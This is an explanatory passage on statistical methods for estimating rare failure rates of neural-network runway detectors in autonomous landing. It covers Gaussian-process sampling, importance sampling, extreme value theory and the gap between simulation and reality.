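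Their method fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the results so far. For every combination of distance and angle, the model predicts whether the detector will fail and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds three test images: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in service. Finally, the researchers evaluate the fitted model on a grid of 250,000 combinations and weight each by its probability in service.

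After 999 images, the method had found 571 failures and estimated the probability of a missed runway at 5.8×10⁻³. Plain sampling would have found about six. The detector's true probability of missing a runway is unknown, but the researchers also tested the method on a mathematical problem with a similar failure region and a known answer. Its error there was 0.7%, compared with at least 26% for four simpler ways of choosing test points.

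These results provide little evidence about integrity, because a missed runway is only a loss of guidance. The failure was also common enough that about 17,000 plain samples would have measured its rate to within 10%. The grid is practical for two variables, but six variables at the same spacing would need more than 10¹⁶ points. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll, time of day, weather and different airports, which would require another way of choosing the points. In 2023, the method was already supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

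### Failures that develop over many images

A single image has a few adjustable conditions, but an approach has new noise and turbulence at every step. This makes importance sampling unstable, because the weight of a run is the product of the p/q ratios from all its steps. If the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the logarithm of the product over 1,500 independent steps has a standard deviation of 3.9. Typical weights then differ by a factor of about 50, and a few runs dominate the estimate.

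State-dependent importance sampling reduces this problem by choosing each disturbance according to the aircraft's current situation. It might leave the first two minutes of an approach almost unchanged, then add strong gusts only when the aircraft is low and already off the centre line. The ratios stay close to 1 wherever the disturbances make no difference. The tester has to learn a good rule from earlier simulations, and a rule that overlooks one kind of failure will still underestimate the probability.

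Another technique trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on simulated runs that came close to failure. The model generates new runs, and the tester retrains it on the worst of them until most of its runs fail. It can represent several kinds of failure at once, which simple sampling distributions do poorly. But it does not directly give the probability of those failures, so it is more useful for finding faults than for showing that a system meets a numerical limit.

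### Extrapolating from the largest errors

Extreme value theory estimates rare errors from the largest ones in a sample. It could be applied to simulated or real approaches. In the **peaks-over-threshold** method, an analyst picks a high threshold u and studies only the errors beyond it. For a wide class of distributions, the excess y above a high enough threshold approximately follows the **generalised Pareto distribution**:

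P(error > u + y | error > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail falls. If ξ is negative, errors have a maximum possible size. If it is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β). If it is positive, the tail is heavy. For example, a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a ξ of 0.2.

Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 approaches and records the largest height error in each. Using one value per approach avoids counting correlated images as separate evidence. The error exceeds 3 m on 100 approaches, and the scale of the fitted tail is 0.5 m. To estimate the error that is exceeded with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per approach, the developer has to extrapolate from a probability of 10⁻², a factor of 100,000.

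| Shape parameter ξ | Height error at 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.4 m |
| 0 | 8.8 m |
| 0.1 | 13.8 m |
| 0.2 | 25.5 m |
| 0.3 | 54 m |

With 100 large errors, the standard error of ξ is about 0.11. If the best estimate is 0.1, the 95% range runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. The data are then consistent with an error of 6 m, which meets the strictest Category I alert limit, and with one of 54 m, which exceeds the loosest. A larger fitted ξ usually comes with a smaller β, but allowing for this narrows the range of the error only to about 7 to 45 m. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 12,000 large errors, or 1.2 million approaches. A lower threshold would supply more data, but it would include ordinary errors that may not follow the same curve.

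The method still improves on fitting a Gaussian to all the errors, because the many small errors no longer determine the shape of the tail. But the theory assumes that errors with a probability of around 10⁻⁷ continue the pattern of those just above the threshold. If the network picks a parallel runway once in 100,000 approaches, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of including no such case, and the other errors would give no sign of it.

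### From simulated to real probabilities

All the simulation methods estimate the probability of failure in a simulated world. In the operating model of Moss and colleagues, glide slope angles have a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.5°. A detector that failed only above 5° would have a failure probability of 3×10⁻⁵. If the standard deviation were 0.4°, the probability would be 3×10⁻⁷. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends heavily on the operating model and recommend learning the model from flight data. Even the established landing simulations depend on assumed conditions, and one of the wind models in the EASA document is based on a sample of about 2,000.

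Simulation-based estimates leave out any conditions that the simulator cannot produce. Ouellette, for example, cut off the Gaussian inputs at about 3.7 standard deviations so that extreme values would not break the simulation. For a camera, the missing conditions might include water droplets on the lens, unusual rubber deposits or a half-finished repainting of the runway. More efficient sampling does not help, because it only searches more thoroughly among the conditions that the simulator can produce.

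Rendered images may also affect the network differently from real ones. *YOLO-RWY*'s lower scores on real images suggest this, although its real and synthetic test sets also contained different landing approaches. Simulation can understate the network's errors, but it can also overstate them, because a network may fail on a rendering flaw that no real camera would record.

One reply is to bound the difference between simulation and reality. Suppose no simulated condition is more than c times as common in service as in the simulator. Suppose also that on a fraction ε of real approaches, the simulator cannot reproduce either the scene or the network's response to it. Counting all of those approaches as failures gives

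P(real) ≤ c × P(simulated) + ε.

The factor c is manageable. If c is 10, the simulated probability must be ten times lower, which importance sampling or subset simulation could show with a modest amount of computation. Bounding ε is harder. To leave room for ε in the Category I budget, a developer might need to show that it is below 10⁻⁷, which would take 30 million real approaches without a mismatch, twice as many as the direct test requires.

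Landing simulations avoid this because engineers understand the physics. An aircraft's response to a 15-knot crosswind is closely related to its response to 12 knots, so engineers can learn about conditions nobody flew from four landings that closely match the simulation. A network's responses to two different runways have no comparable connection, and the networks in the FAA and Daedalean study did much worse on unfamiliar runways. The FAA extends approval from tested to untested airport elevations, but a similar rule for visual conditions would therefore have little basis.

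A more defensible method would use recorded approaches to build a conservative model of the network's errors, including how long they last, and then use the established landing simulation to calculate where the aircraft touches down with those errors. GBAS errors are already handled this way. The simulation would then need to be realistic only in how it models the aircraft, but the error model would still need real data for its tail.

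Rendered scenes are more reliable for comparing systems, since flaws in the simulator affect all of them, though not necessarily equally. Jiang and Yang tested all their landing controllers under the same distribution of conditions for this reason. Simulation can also help identify the conditions in which a system works. Jia (2023), in *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing*, built a simulator in which an aircraft lands using a network's pose estimates, partly to find safe operating conditions.

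The simulator's probabilities hardly matter for finding faults. Developers can examine each of the 571 missed runways, starting with the conditions most likely to occur in service. Moss and colleagues propose flying some of the simulated cases that are safe to fly and comparing the results with the simulation. If a simulated failure does not recur in flight, the developer has lost some time but learned something about the simulator.
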